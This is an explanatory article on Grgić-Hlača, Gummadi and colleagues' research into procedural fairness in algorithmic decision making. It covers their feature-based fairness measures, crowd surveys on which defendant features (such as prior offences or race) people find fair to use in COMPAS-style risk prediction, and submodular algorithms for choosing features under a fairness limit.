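# Krishna Gummadi and Nina Grgić-Hlača on procedural fairness in algorithmic decisions

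## What procedural fairness means and how the authors measure it

Procedural fairness is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the decision itself. Psychologists who study workplaces have long treated the two separately. Computer scientists working on fairness in machine learning mostly studied the fairness of results, checking whether an algorithm's decisions or mistakes fall evenly across groups such as men and women. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues argued that results are only one part of fair decision making, and that people should also judge an algorithm by the information it uses. They proposed asking people which pieces of information are fair to use, then scoring the algorithm by the share of people who accept every piece it uses.

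When they wrote the paper, Nina Grgić-Hlača, Muhammad Bilal Zafar and Krishna Gummadi were at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Germany, and Adrian Weller was at the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute. The same four had presented a first version of the argument, *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, at a 2016 symposium on machine learning and the law. Gummadi joined the MPI-SWS faculty in 2005 and became a director only in June 2019, according to the institute's announcement. *Krishna Gummadi's Short Bio*, from MPI-SWS, also lists him as a director, and as a professor at Saarland University. Grgić-Hlača came to the institute with a master's degree in information science and philosophy from Zagreb, and Gummadi co-advised her doctorate. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača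 and colleagues, 2025) lists her at MPI-SWS and the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods.

### Fair outcomes and fair process

In a bail decision, a court decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and it may use a classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes) to predict whether the defendant will reoffend. The classifier's outcomes are unfair in one familiar sense if, among defendants who would not have reoffended, it flags black people more often than white people. People can also object to the classifier's features, which are the pieces of information it takes as input. The lecture slides for *Understanding and Accounting for Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, by Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues, give the example of the criminal record of the defendant's father. Someone might object to using that record even if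 the classifier made mistakes equally often for both groups.

Resolving one complaint may not resolve the other. A programmer could equalise the error rates but still use the father's record, or remove every objectionable feature and still find more mistakes about one group. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues call the fairness of outcomes distributive or outcome fairness, and the fairness of how a decision is made procedural or process fairness.

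They classify most earlier formal definitions of fairness as outcome fairness. These include the rules that people with similar qualifications should get similar decisions whatever their sex or race, that groups should receive good decisions in similar proportions, and that error rates should be similar across groups. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) draws the line differently. It treats whether changing an applicant's race would change a hiring decision as a question of procedure, and lists the choice of features as one of many facets of procedural fairness. The 2018 measures therefore cover only the inputs, which are one part of the procedure.

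The distinction comes from research on organisational justice, which studies how fair people find their treatment by employers and other organisations. The 2018 paper cites Greenberg (1987), whose *A Taxonomy of Organizational Justice Theories* sorts the field's theories along two dimensions, including one that separates process from content. There is some evidence that process and content matter to people in different ways. Folger and Konovsky surveyed 217 employees for *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions* (1989). They found that distributive justice did more to explain employees' satisfaction with their pay, while procedural justice did more to explain their trust in their supervisor and commitment to the organisation.

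The 2018 measures also take from organisational justice the idea that an act counts as just because someone perceives it as just. They count perceptions, whereas a moral philosopher would judge the act against a theory of what is right. The authors do liken process fairness to deontological ethics, on which some acts are wrong whatever their results, and outcome fairness to utilitarian ethics. The comparison is a bit loose, because two of their three measures let people change their minds about a feature once they learn its results.

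### Why a feature might be unfair to use

Anti-discrimination law, as the authors read it, marks each feature as sensitive or not. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues name four considerations that can make a feature more or less fair to use, and that methods concerned only with outcomes overlook:

- Volitionality: whether the feature reflects a choice the person made. The number of prior offences does. Age and race do not.
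- Reliability: how well anyone can assess the feature. In a credit decision, past bankruptcies are easy to count, but an applicant's opinions about bankruptcy are harder to establish.
- Privacy: whether using the feature violates the person's privacy.
- Relevance: whether the feature has a causal connection with the outcome.

(A follow-up, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, extends the list to eight such properties.)

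Data often lack this kind of knowledge. A table of defendants can show how closely age tracks reoffending, but not whether it is reasonable to hold someone's age against them. The authors therefore turn to people's moral judgements, an approach they say was inspired by *On dividing justly* (1984). In that study, Yaari and Bar-Hillel used experimental data on ethical judgements to evaluate several ways of dividing goods, including utilitarianism and maximin, the rule that favours whoever would end up with least. Their study concerns distribution rather than procedure, but the method of testing a rule against what people find fair applies to both.

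The authors think people understand volitionality, reliability, privacy and relevance well, but are bad at predicting how a feature will affect the decisions. So the authors compute from the data whether a feature makes predictions more accurate or widens the gap between groups, and ask people only whether the feature would be fair to use if it had that effect.

### COMPAS and the two datasets

COMPAS is a commercial US tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. According to Grgić-Hlača's lecture slides, its questionnaire has 137 questions on ten topics, including current charges, criminal history, the criminal records of friends and family, the quality of the defendant's social life and behaviour in school. None of the questions is about a sensitive feature such as race. COMPAS is a natural case for a finer measure because someone who checked only for sensitive features would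 not object to any of its inputs.

COMPAS's own dataset is not public, so the authors used records that ProPublica, a US news organisation, had gathered on every criminal defendant screened with COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's findings about possible racial bias in the tool had already prompted follow-up studies. The records show whether each defendant reoffended, and the authors took nine features from them: the number of prior offences, the description of the charge (such as grand theft or drug possession), its degree (misdemeanour or felony), separate counts of juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours and other juvenile offences, and the defendant's age, sex and race. They included race although the COMPAS questionnaire has no question about it. The authors trained their own classifiers on ProPublica's data, and the scores they report are for those classifiers,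 not for COMPAS.

Their other dataset comes from the New York Police Department's stop-question-and-frisk programme, in which officers stopped people they suspected of criminal activity. The classifier predicts whether the person stopped is carrying an illegal weapon, a task that Goel, Rao and Shroff designed for an earlier study. The authors used the records for 2011 and 30 features. Some features describe the stop (a witness report, a suspicious bulge, the time, the precinct) and others the person's body (height, build, weight, race). Others, like "acting furtively", rest on an officer's impression, which may be unreliable. Because 97% of the raw cases fell into one class, a classifier could have been right 97% of the time by always giving the same answer. The authors therefore drew a sample with equal numbers from each class, on which such a classifier is right half the time.

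### The three measures

Let $F$ be the set of features that a classifier uses, and $U$ the set of people the researchers survey. Each person answers yes or no to whether each feature is fair to use. The classifier's process fairness is the fraction of people in $U$ who consider every feature in $F$ fair to use. This measure has three versions, which differ in what people know about a feature's effects when they answer.

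For feature-apriori fairness they know nothing about the effects. Write $U_f$ for the people who accept feature $f$ on those terms. Then

$$\text{feature-apriori fairness}(F) = \frac{\left|\bigcap_{f \in F} U_f\right|}{|U|}$$

The large intersection sign keeps only those people who belong to $U_f$ for every $f$ in the set, and the vertical bars count them.

Feature-accuracy fairness takes in a desirable effect. Write $U_f^A$ for the people who accept $f$ if it increases the classifier's accuracy:

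$$\text{feature-accuracy fairness}(F) = \frac{\left|\bigcap_{f \in F} A(U_f, U_f^A)\right|}{|U|}, \qquad A(U_f, U_f^A) = \begin{cases} U_f^A & \text{if } f \text{ increases accuracy} \\ U_f & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula therefore uses people's answers about an accuracy-raising feature only when the feature does raise accuracy. Otherwise, it uses their initial views.

Feature-disparity fairness has the same shape, with an undesirable effect in place of the desirable one. Write $U_f^D$ for the people who accept $f$ even if it increases disparity in outcomes:

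$$\text{feature-disparity fairness}(F) = \frac{\left|\bigcap_{f \in F} D(U_f, U_f^D)\right|}{|U|}, \qquad D(U_f, U_f^D) = \begin{cases} U_f^D & \text{if } f \text{ increases disparity} \\ U_f & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The authors define disparity as the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white people plus the gap in false negative rates. For COMPAS, false positives are people who were predicted to reoffend but did not, and false negatives are people who were predicted not to reoffend but did. The formula would also work with other definitions of disparity.

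Both conditional measures need a rule for when a feature "increases" something. The authors add $f$ to a classifier with no features and require a rise of at least 5% of the range between that classifier and one with all the features. If the two classifiers had accuracies of 56% and 68%, the range would be 12 percentage points, and $f$ on its own would have to add at least 0.6 of a point. The comparison always starts with no features, so the other features in $F$ don't affect whether $f$ counts as raising accuracy. This is a simplification, since a feature that helps alone may add nothing once a similar one is included. In the 2016 version, the authors compared the full classifier with the same classifier minus $f$. They report that other reasonable choices gave qualitatively similar results on their datasets.

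An invented example with ten respondents and three features shows how the counting works. Suppose using age as a feature raises accuracy but also widens the gap in mistakes between groups, and nobody changes their mind about the other two features. The table lists by number the respondents counted in each formula.

| Feature | Told nothing | Accuracy version | Disparity version |
|---|---|---|---|
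| Prior offences | 1–9 | 1–9 | 1–9 |
| Charge degree | 1–7, 10 | 1–7, 10 | 1–7, 10 |
| Age | 3, 4, 5, 8, 9 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 3, 5, 9 |
| Accept all three | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3, 5 |
| Score | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

When respondents know nothing about effects, nine of them accept prior offences, eight accept charge degree and five accept age. The average of those shares is 0.73, but the score is 0.3 because only respondents 3, 4 and 5 accept all three features. Respondents 8 and 9 accept age but reject charge degree, and rejecting any one feature excludes a respondent from the count.

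The share of respondents who accept each feature does not determine the score either, so researchers need every person's full set of answers to compute it. With the same shares, the score would have been 0.5 if the five who accept age had all been among respondents 1 to 7, and 0.2 if each objector had objected to only one feature.

They also need to decide whom to ask. The 2016 paper defined $U$ as all members of society, while the 2018 paper defines it as the people the researchers actually query. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked online workers. They say explicitly that they do not claim this is the right group, and add that one could ask experts instead. Another group might well give the same classifier a different score. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), which restates the three definitions, adds the worry that a measure based on people's perceptions may let in hidden discrimination or human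 prejudice.

### The cap and the empty classifier

A person counts toward a classifier's score only if they accept every feature it uses, so the score can't exceed the share of people who accept its least accepted feature. In the 2016 survey, 21% of respondents thought race fair to use when they knew nothing about its effects, so any classifier that uses race scores at most 0.21. Adding features can lower the score or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. If the score were an average across features, a designer could offset an objectionable feature by adding widely accepted ones. Race at 21% and eight features at 90% would average 0.82.

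The same strictness tends to lower the scores of classifiers with many inputs. Suppose a classifier uses ten features, each accepted by 95% of people. If a different 5% objects to each feature, the classifier scores 0.5. That is correct as a measure of how many people accept all the inputs, but it seems harsh as a measure of how objectionable the inputs are.

At the other end, a classifier with no features scores a perfect 1, since there is nothing for anyone to reject. It makes the same prediction about everybody, so a court would learn nothing from it about any particular defendant. In the 2016 paper, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that it scored 1.00 on all three measures with the ProPublica data and was right 56% of the time, against 68% for the most accurate classifier they trained. Its outcome fairness is also perfect, because its error rates are the same for every group. If it predicts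 that no defendant will reoffend, for example, every group has a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 100%. The score reflects only objections to the features a classifier uses, so it would not register a defendant's complaint that the court had ignored everything about the case.

The authors acknowledge that this classifier is uninformative. They keep the definition and weigh the score against accuracy. One can look for the most accurate classifier whose unfairness (one minus the score) stays within a chosen limit, or for the fairest classifier whose accuracy stays above a chosen floor. With the unfairness limit at zero, the search on the ProPublica data returns the empty set of features. To get a classifier that tells defendants apart, whoever applies the method has to accept that some people will object to a feature it uses and decide how many objectors to allow.

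## What people judge fair to use, and why

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues first asked people which features are fair to use in 2016, in a survey of 100 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They admitted only "master" workers, who have a record of doing tasks reliably. The workers said whether it was fair to use each of the nine features in the ProPublica data to estimate an offender's risk of reoffending. They then said whether it would be fair if the feature made the estimate more accurate, and whether it would be fair if the feature made black people more likely than white people to be rated high-risk. The table gives the share who answered "fair".

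| Feature | Told nothing | If it raises accuracy | If it widens the racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Charge description | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Charge degree | 85% | 91% | 69% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 65% | 71% | 53% |
| Other juvenile offences | 63% | 69% | 52% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Sex | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

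The features rank in the same order on all three questions. The prospect of better accuracy raised acceptance most for the features that people considered least fair to use. The share of workers who accepted the use of sex rose from 26% to 55%, and the share who accepted the use of race doubled. But 58% still thought it unfair to use race when it made the estimate more accurate.

Women were less willing than men to accept the use of juvenile records (67% versus 80% for juvenile felonies). Only 16 of the 100 workers were non-white and only three were black, so the survey shows little about the views of the people a racial gap would harm.

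### The larger survey of 2018

For the 2018 paper, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had 200 workers judge each feature and added the 30 features from the stop-and-frisk data. They left "fair" undefined because they wanted people's intuitive sense of it. They also reworded the question about disparity to describe one group as more likely to be *falsely* predicted to be high risk. The 2016 wording described a gap in risk assessments, which can exist even when error rates are equal. The new wording is closer to their measure of disparity, though it mentions only one of the two kinds of error in that measure.

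In the 2018 study, they removed the judgements of the few workers (under 5%) whose answers looked inconsistent. These workers had called a feature unfair at first but fair if it increased disparity, or fair at first but unfair if it increased accuracy. The 2016 data included such answers. Removing them guarantees the direction of both effects in the 2018 data, because learning that a feature improves accuracy can then only raise its acceptance, and learning that it increases disparity can only lower it. The effects still seem to be real, since the unfiltered 2016 answers moved the same way except for a small dip for prior offences.

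The ranking was again the same across the three questions. Workers were most accepting of the current charge and the adult record, less accepting of juvenile records, and least accepting of age, sex and race. This order fits the authors' point about volitionality, since people don't choose the least accepted features. The stop-and-frisk answers followed a similar pattern. Workers rated suspicion of a violent crime fairer to use than "acting furtively", and rated both fairer than sex or race. Fitting a suspect's description was an exception. People don't choose their build or height, but workers were fairly comfortable with using a match, which suggests that a feature's relevance to the case can outweigh the lack of choice.

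Answers were similar across gender and race but differed by political views. Very conservative workers rated features as fairer than very liberal workers did. When workers were told that a feature would increase disparity, acceptance fell much more among very liberal workers.

### Eight properties that might explain the answers

Those surveys recorded what people accept but not their reasons. In the follow-up with Elissa Redmiles, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed that people judge a feature by its "latent properties", meaning qualities that people attribute to it. Relevance, reliability, privacy and volitionality carried over from the earlier paper. That paper had explained relevance as a causal connection with the outcome, which the follow-up made a property of its own. The four additions were:

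- Causes outcome: the feature can lead the defendant to breach bail.
- Causes vicious cycle: using the feature can trap people in worsening circumstances. If courts treat defendants more harshly because their friends have criminal records, for example, more people end up with such friends.
- Causes disparity in outcomes: using the feature can harm groups that the law protects.
- Caused by sensitive group membership: belonging to such a group can bring about the feature.

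In September and October 2017 the authors surveyed 196 Mechanical Turk workers and a panel of 380 people who roughly matched the US census. They asked about ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire, each with a sample question such as "How many of your friends have ever been arrested?" Respondents rated on a seven-point scale whether it was fair to use each kind of information in a bail decision, and whether each of the eight properties applied to it. The shares below are for the Mechanical Turk workers, and workers not included in them gave a neutral rating.

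| Information about the defendant | Unfair | Fair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 3% | 95% |
| Own criminal history | 3% | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 24% | 68% |
| Stability of job and housing | 29% | 62% |
| Personality | 44% | 46% |
| Criminal attitudes | 51% | 40% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 64% | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 67% | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 70% | 23% |
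| Education and school behaviour | 71% | 21% |

Majorities judged five of the ten features unfair to use, though none of the five was race or gender and anti-discrimination law would not restrict their use. Comfortable majorities rejected four of them. The count of five is slightly uncertain because only a bare majority rejected the fifth, criminal attitudes, and the census-matched panel was more inclined to call features fair. COMPAS assesses criminal attitudes with questions such as whether a hungry person has a right to steal.

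In a pilot survey, people picked reasons for their judgements from the list of eight. They cited relevance in 74% of responses, and reliability and whether the feature causes the outcome in more than 40% each. Under 3% of respondents chose "other", so the list seems to cover most of the reasons people would give.

### Do people disagree about facts or about morals?

The researchers then tried to predict each person's fairness judgement from that person's ratings of the eight properties. They used logistic regression, which weights each input and converts the weighted sum into a probability. A single model for all respondents, with neutral answers counted as "fair", was right 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% for the panel. It did best on strong opinions and worst on mild ones, misclassifying 36% of the "slightly unfair" ratings but only 1% of the "completely fair" ones.

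Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer from this that people use a feature's properties to judge its fairness in much the same way, and disagree mainly because they rate those properties differently. The researchers find this encouraging because if better data could settle whether a feature causes reoffending, for example, people might come to agree about whether it is fair to use.

Based on the Mechanical Turk workers' answers, someone who ignored the property ratings and always guessed the majority's answer for each feature would have been right about 72% of the time. The model's accuracy of 88% is well above that, so the ratings help explain why one person accepts a feature that another rejects.

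The disagreement is less clearly about facts. Relevance had the largest weight in the model. Each extra point of relevance on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds that a person called the feature fair by 2.47, compared with 1.29 for causing the outcome and 1.27 for reliability. But whether school grades are "relevant" to a bail decision is only partly a factual question. A person who thinks courts should not consider grades might well call them irrelevant, even while believing that they predict reoffending.

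For *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (2021), Albach and James Wright at the University of Alberta surveyed a total of 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers about decisions on bail, child protection, hospital care, insurance rates, loans and unemployment aid. The eight properties again predicted people's judgements well, with 82% accuracy across the six domains combined. A model trained on one kind of decision was right about 80% of the time on the others, which supports the idea of a shared way of reasoning. But relevance alone usually predicted judgements better than the other seven properties together, and Albach found the same when reanalysing the 2018 data.

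To learn what respondents meant by "relevant", Albach ran the survey again with 585 workers, replacing relevance with a more specific property, whether using the feature would increase the accuracy of the decisions. In every domain except hospital care, the full model then predicted judgements less well than before, which suggests that some people had used "relevant" to mean something like "fair". "Increases accuracy" alone still usually predicted judgements better than the other seven properties together. But with white respondents left out, whether the feature causes the outcome was the best single predictor for hospital care, and with men left out, "increases accuracy" lost its advantage for insurance.

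Albach's result supports the factual reading in one way, because data can settle whether a feature increases accuracy. But the respondents were reporting their beliefs about accuracy, and a person who already objects to a feature may be slower to believe that it works. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that asking about fairness barely changed how people rated the properties. That rules out an effect of the question, but opinions about fairness that people already held could still have affected their ratings.

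The authors also say that disagreement about causes is especially important, including disagreement about whether membership of a protected group brings about a feature. Their respondents did disagree most about the two properties connected with discrimination. Yet neither had a significant effect on fairness judgements once the model included the other properties, so settling those questions might not change many minds. (The ten features did not include race or sex, which may have given people little occasion to object on grounds of discrimination. In the 2016 survey, the prospect of a racial gap lowered acceptance of all nine features.)

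The best evidence of moral disagreement comes from the questions that stated a fact. Very liberal and very conservative workers in the 2018 survey were both told that a feature would increase disparity, and the very liberal workers changed their answers much more. That difference is hard to explain as a dispute about the fact itself. The 2016 answers about race also suggest moral disagreement, since 42% accepted using race if it raised accuracy and 58% did not. Factual beliefs probably account for much of the disagreement over features like school behaviour, but better data alone would not produce agreement about race or about how much disparity matters.

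### Political views and personal experience

In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022) studied which people are more accepting of the use of particular features. They recruited people in the US through Prolific, another site for paid surveys, and made an extra effort to find right-leaning respondents. The final sample of 329 people rated eight of the nine ProPublica features on a seven-point scale.

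On a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, each step toward conservative was associated with an average rise of 0.236 points in perceived fairness, or about one point across the whole scale. The association was strongest for juvenile records and absent only for sex. Liberals and conservatives still ranked the features in nearly the same order, so a designer who only wanted to know which feature to drop first would get much the same advice from both. The process fairness score would differ between them, however, because it depends on how many people accept the features, not on how they rank them.

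People who had attended a bail hearing were less accepting of juvenile records, rating the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower than other respondents did and juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower. Their ratings across all eight features together did not differ significantly. This evidence is weaker than the result on politics because only about 48 respondents had been to a hearing, and with ten characteristics examined for each of eight features, a chance finding or two would not be surprising. The study also can't show whether the hearing changed people's views. People with a job or education in law or crime showed no clear difference, but there were only 25 of them.

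The 2022 study found no overall link between people's fairness judgments and their gender or education. *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) found links with both, but in a much smaller sample. Women rated the fairness of features at 53 out of 100 on average and men at 65, and ratings fell as education rose.

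### How researchers present the features

That smaller study mainly tested whether presentation changes people's answers. The researchers recruited 80 US participants and analysed the answers of 75. Some participants saw the data on each feature as a scatterplot, and others read a short text summary. They then decided whether to include the feature in an algorithm that predicts reoffending or loan default. Text made people more willing to include features specific to the decision, such as prior convictions or the size of the loan, but less willing to include age, so the format could affect both which features people accept and how many.

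One participant told van Berkel and colleagues that knowing what else the algorithm used might have changed their opinion of a feature. This is a problem for a score built from answers about one feature at a time, because someone might accept age alongside a full criminal record but object to it as the only input.

An earlier experiment shows how far answers can differ between studies. In *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2019) showed 90 US workers a chart of how reoffending varied with each feature, then asked whether the feature would introduce unwanted bias and should be removed. About 87% voted to keep age, while only 44% of respondents in the 2016 study had called it fair. Some workers clearly deferred to the charts. One wrote about race, "I really hate to include this one, but the chart doesn't lie." But the two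 studies asked different questions, so the charts may explain only part of the gap.

However, only 13% of participants voted to include handedness, even after seeing a chart, invented by the researchers, in which left-handed defendants reoffended more often. People seem to want a plausible reason for a feature to matter as well as a pattern in the data.

Sixty of the workers voted in groups of three. Where a group disagreed, its members discussed the feature and voted again, and 22% of those second votes differed from the first. The figure was 30% in groups with an appointed leader and 15% in groups without one. A survey of people answering alone may therefore give a different score from a panel that discusses the features.

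Whether the decision-maker is described as a computer or a person may matter less. In a pilot with 50 workers, Albach described some decisions as made by machine learning and others as made by people, and found no significant difference in how fair the features seemed. A sample that small could easily miss a modest effect.

### Evidence from outside the United States

Six of these seven studies recruited only people in the US, and Albach's used a US platform. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues expected the shared way of reasoning to depend on a society's norms, and suggested repeating the study elsewhere. There was still little research on features a few years later. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, lists six studies of how fair people find an algorithm's inputs.

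More recent international studies mostly address other questions. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) compares which statistical definitions of fair outcomes people prefer in different countries. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports a bilingual survey in Bangladesh, mostly of university students. Its preliminary results link perceived fairness to the harm people expect, their own identity and how transparent the system is. Lima and colleagues asked in 2025 how fair it was for an algorithm to make hiring or bail recommendations at all. None of the three studies tests whether people outside the US would rank prior offences, age and race in the same order, or give relevance the same weight.

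## Choosing features under a fairness limit

Once a survey has recorded who objects to which features, a designer can use the answers to choose between classifiers. Let $S$ be a set of features, $\text{acc}(S)$ the accuracy of a classifier trained on them, and $\text{unf}(S)$ its unfairness, which is one minus its process fairness score. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues pose two problems. In one, the designer sets a limit $t$ on unfairness and looks for the most accurate classifier within it:

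$$\max_{S} \ \text{acc}(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{unf}(S) \le t$$

With $t = 0.3$, for example, at most 30% of respondents may object to anything the classifier uses. In the other problem, the designer sets a floor $t$ on accuracy and looks for the classifier with the fewest objectors:

$$\min_{S} \ \text{unf}(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{acc}(S) \ge t$$

Training a classifier on every possible set of features and picking the best one that qualifies would solve either problem, but each extra feature doubles the number of sets. The nine features in the ProPublica data give $2^9 = 512$ classifiers, which a computer can train quickly. The 30 features in the stop-and-frisk data give about 1.1 billion, which the authors call unworkable, and a tool that treated each of the 137 COMPAS questions as a feature would have about $10^{41}$. The authors therefore wanted a method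 that finds a good classifier while training only a small fraction of them. Such methods exist for functions with diminishing returns.

### Why unfairness has diminishing returns

A function of sets is submodular if adding an item changes its value less, or no more, as the set grows. For unfairness, this means that if every feature in a set $A$ is also in a larger set $B$, and $f$ is in neither, then

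$$\text{unf}(A \cup \{f\}) - \text{unf}(A) \ \ge \ \text{unf}(B \cup \{f\}) - \text{unf}(B)$$

The proof is short because unfairness is just the share of people who object to at least one feature in the set.

1. Adding $f$ to $A$ raises unfairness by the share of people who object to $f$ but to nothing in $A$. These are the new objectors.
2. Anyone who objects to nothing in $B$ also objects to nothing in $A$, because $B$ contains all of $A$.
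3. So every new objector that $f$ brings to $B$ is also a new objector that it brings to $A$, and the rise for $B$ can't be the larger one.

Unfairness is also monotone, meaning that adding a feature can't lower it. In the invented example with ten respondents, five object to age when they know nothing about its effects. If the classifier already uses prior offences, adding age brings only four new objectors, because respondent 10 objects to both.

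### What to compare each feature with

The proof assumes that the same people always object to a given feature. This is always true for feature-apriori fairness. For the two conditional measures, who objects depends on whether the feature raises accuracy or disparity. The 2018 comparison with an empty classifier gives each feature a single answer, regardless of which other features the classifier uses, so the same proof applies.

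In 2016, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues compared a classifier that uses a feature $f$ with the same classifier minus $f$. Under this comparison, the set of people who object to $f$ can change when the designer adds another feature. Suppose 20% of people accept $f$ outright and 60% accept it if it improves accuracy, everyone accepts $g$, and $f$ improves accuracy only when $g$ is present. A classifier that uses $f$ alone has a fairness score of 0.2. Adding $g$ makes $f$ useful and raises the score to 0.6. Unfairness falls from 0.8 to 0.4 when the designer adds a feature, so it is no longer monotone.

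Diminishing returns can fail too. Suppose instead that $f$ repeats most of the information in $g$, so that it helps on its own but not once $g$ is present. Then $f$ adds 0.4 to unfairness on its own, because 60% of people accept it when it helps, but 0.8 when added to $g$, because only 20% accept it when it doesn't. In 2016 the authors described all their measures as submodular, but the two conditional measures, as defined then, are not submodular in general.

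The 2018 definition solves this problem but is less realistic. When $f$ helps only alongside $g$, the definition counts $f$ as unhelpful even in classifiers that include $g$. The proof would still work if each feature were compared with a classifier that uses all the other features, instead of with the empty classifier, because who objects to each feature would still be fixed in advance.

### How the search works

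The algorithms come from *Submodular Optimization with Submodular Cover and Submodular Knapsack Constraints* (Iyer and Bilmes, 2013), which studies how to maximise one submodular function while capping another, and how to minimise one while keeping another above a floor. Both problems are hard partly because the amount an item adds to the function being capped or minimised depends on what else is in the set. Iyer and Bilmes replace that function with a simpler one in which every item adds a fixed amount, and then improve those amounts in rounds.

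For the problem with an unfairness limit, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with no features, and price each feature at the share of people who object to it.
2. Build a set greedily, adding features that bring the most accuracy for their price until nothing more fits within the limit.
3. Recalculate the prices so that the total is exactly right for the set just found, and build a new set with them.
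4. Repeat until the set stops changing.

Adding up the features' initial unfairness scores overstates the unfairness of a set, because a person who objects to two features is counted twice. In the ten-respondent example, the scores are 0.1 for prior offences, 0.2 for charge degree and 0.5 for age. They add up to 0.8, but the true unfairness of all three together is 0.7. With a limit of 0.75, the first round would therefore reject the full set, although it is within the limit. Suppose the round ends with prior offences and age. Their true unfairness is 0.5, so the algorithm starts the next round from 0.5 instead of the sum of their scores, 0.6. Adding charge degree brings the total to 0.7, so all three features fit.

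Overestimating unfairness also has an advantage. The estimate for a set of features is never lower than the set's true unfairness, so if the estimate is within the limit, the true unfairness is too.

When the problem sets a minimum accuracy, the algorithm estimates each feature's contribution to unfairness in the same way. In each round, it adds the features that give the most accuracy relative to their estimated unfairness until accuracy reaches the minimum, then recalculates the estimates.

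### How far the guarantees apply

If accuracy and unfairness were both monotone and submodular, the search with an unfairness limit would come with a guarantee. Iyer and Bilmes prove that it finds a set with at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Applied to this problem, the value is the gain in accuracy over a classifier with no features. But "best possible" here refers to the best set under a tighter limit than the designer's own, namely the designer's limit divided by

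$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)(1-\kappa)}$$

$K$ is the largest number of features that fit within the limit, and the curvature $\kappa$ measures how much people's objections overlap. If nobody objects to more than one feature, $\kappa$ is 0 and the divisor is 1. If, for some feature, everyone who objects to it also objects to another feature, $\kappa$ is 1 and the divisor is $K$. For example, if up to six features fit within a limit of 0.6, the guarantee could be as weak as 63% of the gain available at a limit of 0.1.

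Curvature is probably close to 1 in surveys like these, because few people would object only to the number of prior offences. Iyer and Bilmes also prove that no fast algorithm can do much better in the worst case, though they found that their methods typically performed much better than the worst case.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues state the guarantee differently. Their version keeps the designer's own limit as the standard but allows the chosen set to exceed it by up to the same factor. They therefore warn that the search might return a set that breaks the limit. That seems overcautious for the search described above, because it never underestimates unfairness.

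Accuracy is the larger difficulty because it is neither strictly monotone nor submodular. A new feature can make a classifier worse on cases it hasn't seen, and two features can improve accuracy more together than the sum of their separate improvements. The authors rely on a weaker property, weak submodularity, from *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* by Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016). It is defined by a ratio, which is the sum of the gains from adding each of several features separately to the same starting set, divided by the gain from adding them all at once. A function is submodular if this ratio is always at least 1. If the ratio can fall below 1 but always stays above some positive number $\gamma$, the function is weakly submodular, and a greedy search for the best set of a given size still achieves at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best value. This guarantee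 is 63% when $\gamma$ is 1, 39% when it is 0.5 and about 10% when it is 0.1.

Elenberg and colleagues prove this for functions that curve enough but not too sharply. Their result covers logistic regression with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose this model partly for that reason. But the theorem concerns the log-likelihood, which measures how well the predicted probabilities fit the data, while the accuracy in the two problems is the share of correct predictions. A feature might improve the fit by moving a defendant's predicted risk from 60% to 80% without changing the prediction. It might also improve the overall fit but move a few borderline cases to the wrong side of 50%. In the 2018 paper, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues say that accuracy itself is weakly submodular, but in their conference slides they more precisely attribute the property to the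 logistic loss. So the theory gives a reason to expect a greedy search to do well, but doesn't guarantee any particular level of accuracy. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues accept that the bounds of Iyer and Bilmes need not hold here and rely on experiments.

### How well the search did

The authors ran each search at 21 evenly spaced thresholds and compared the results with the true optimum, which they found by training a classifier on every subset of features. For the stop-and-frisk data, they could do this only with the 16 most informative features, which required 65,536 classifiers. The fast methods came very close to the optimum on both datasets. The authors also ran these methods on all 30 stop-and-frisk features, but nobody knows the optimum there, so that run shows only that the methods can handle 30 features, not how good their results are.

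When the authors set a limit on unfairness, every set the search returned respected it. When they set a floor on accuracy, the search sometimes fell just short:

| Data | Runs below the accuracy floor | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| ProPublica, 9 features | 1 of 21 | 0.001 |
| Stop-and-frisk, 16 features | 2 of 21 | 0.001 |
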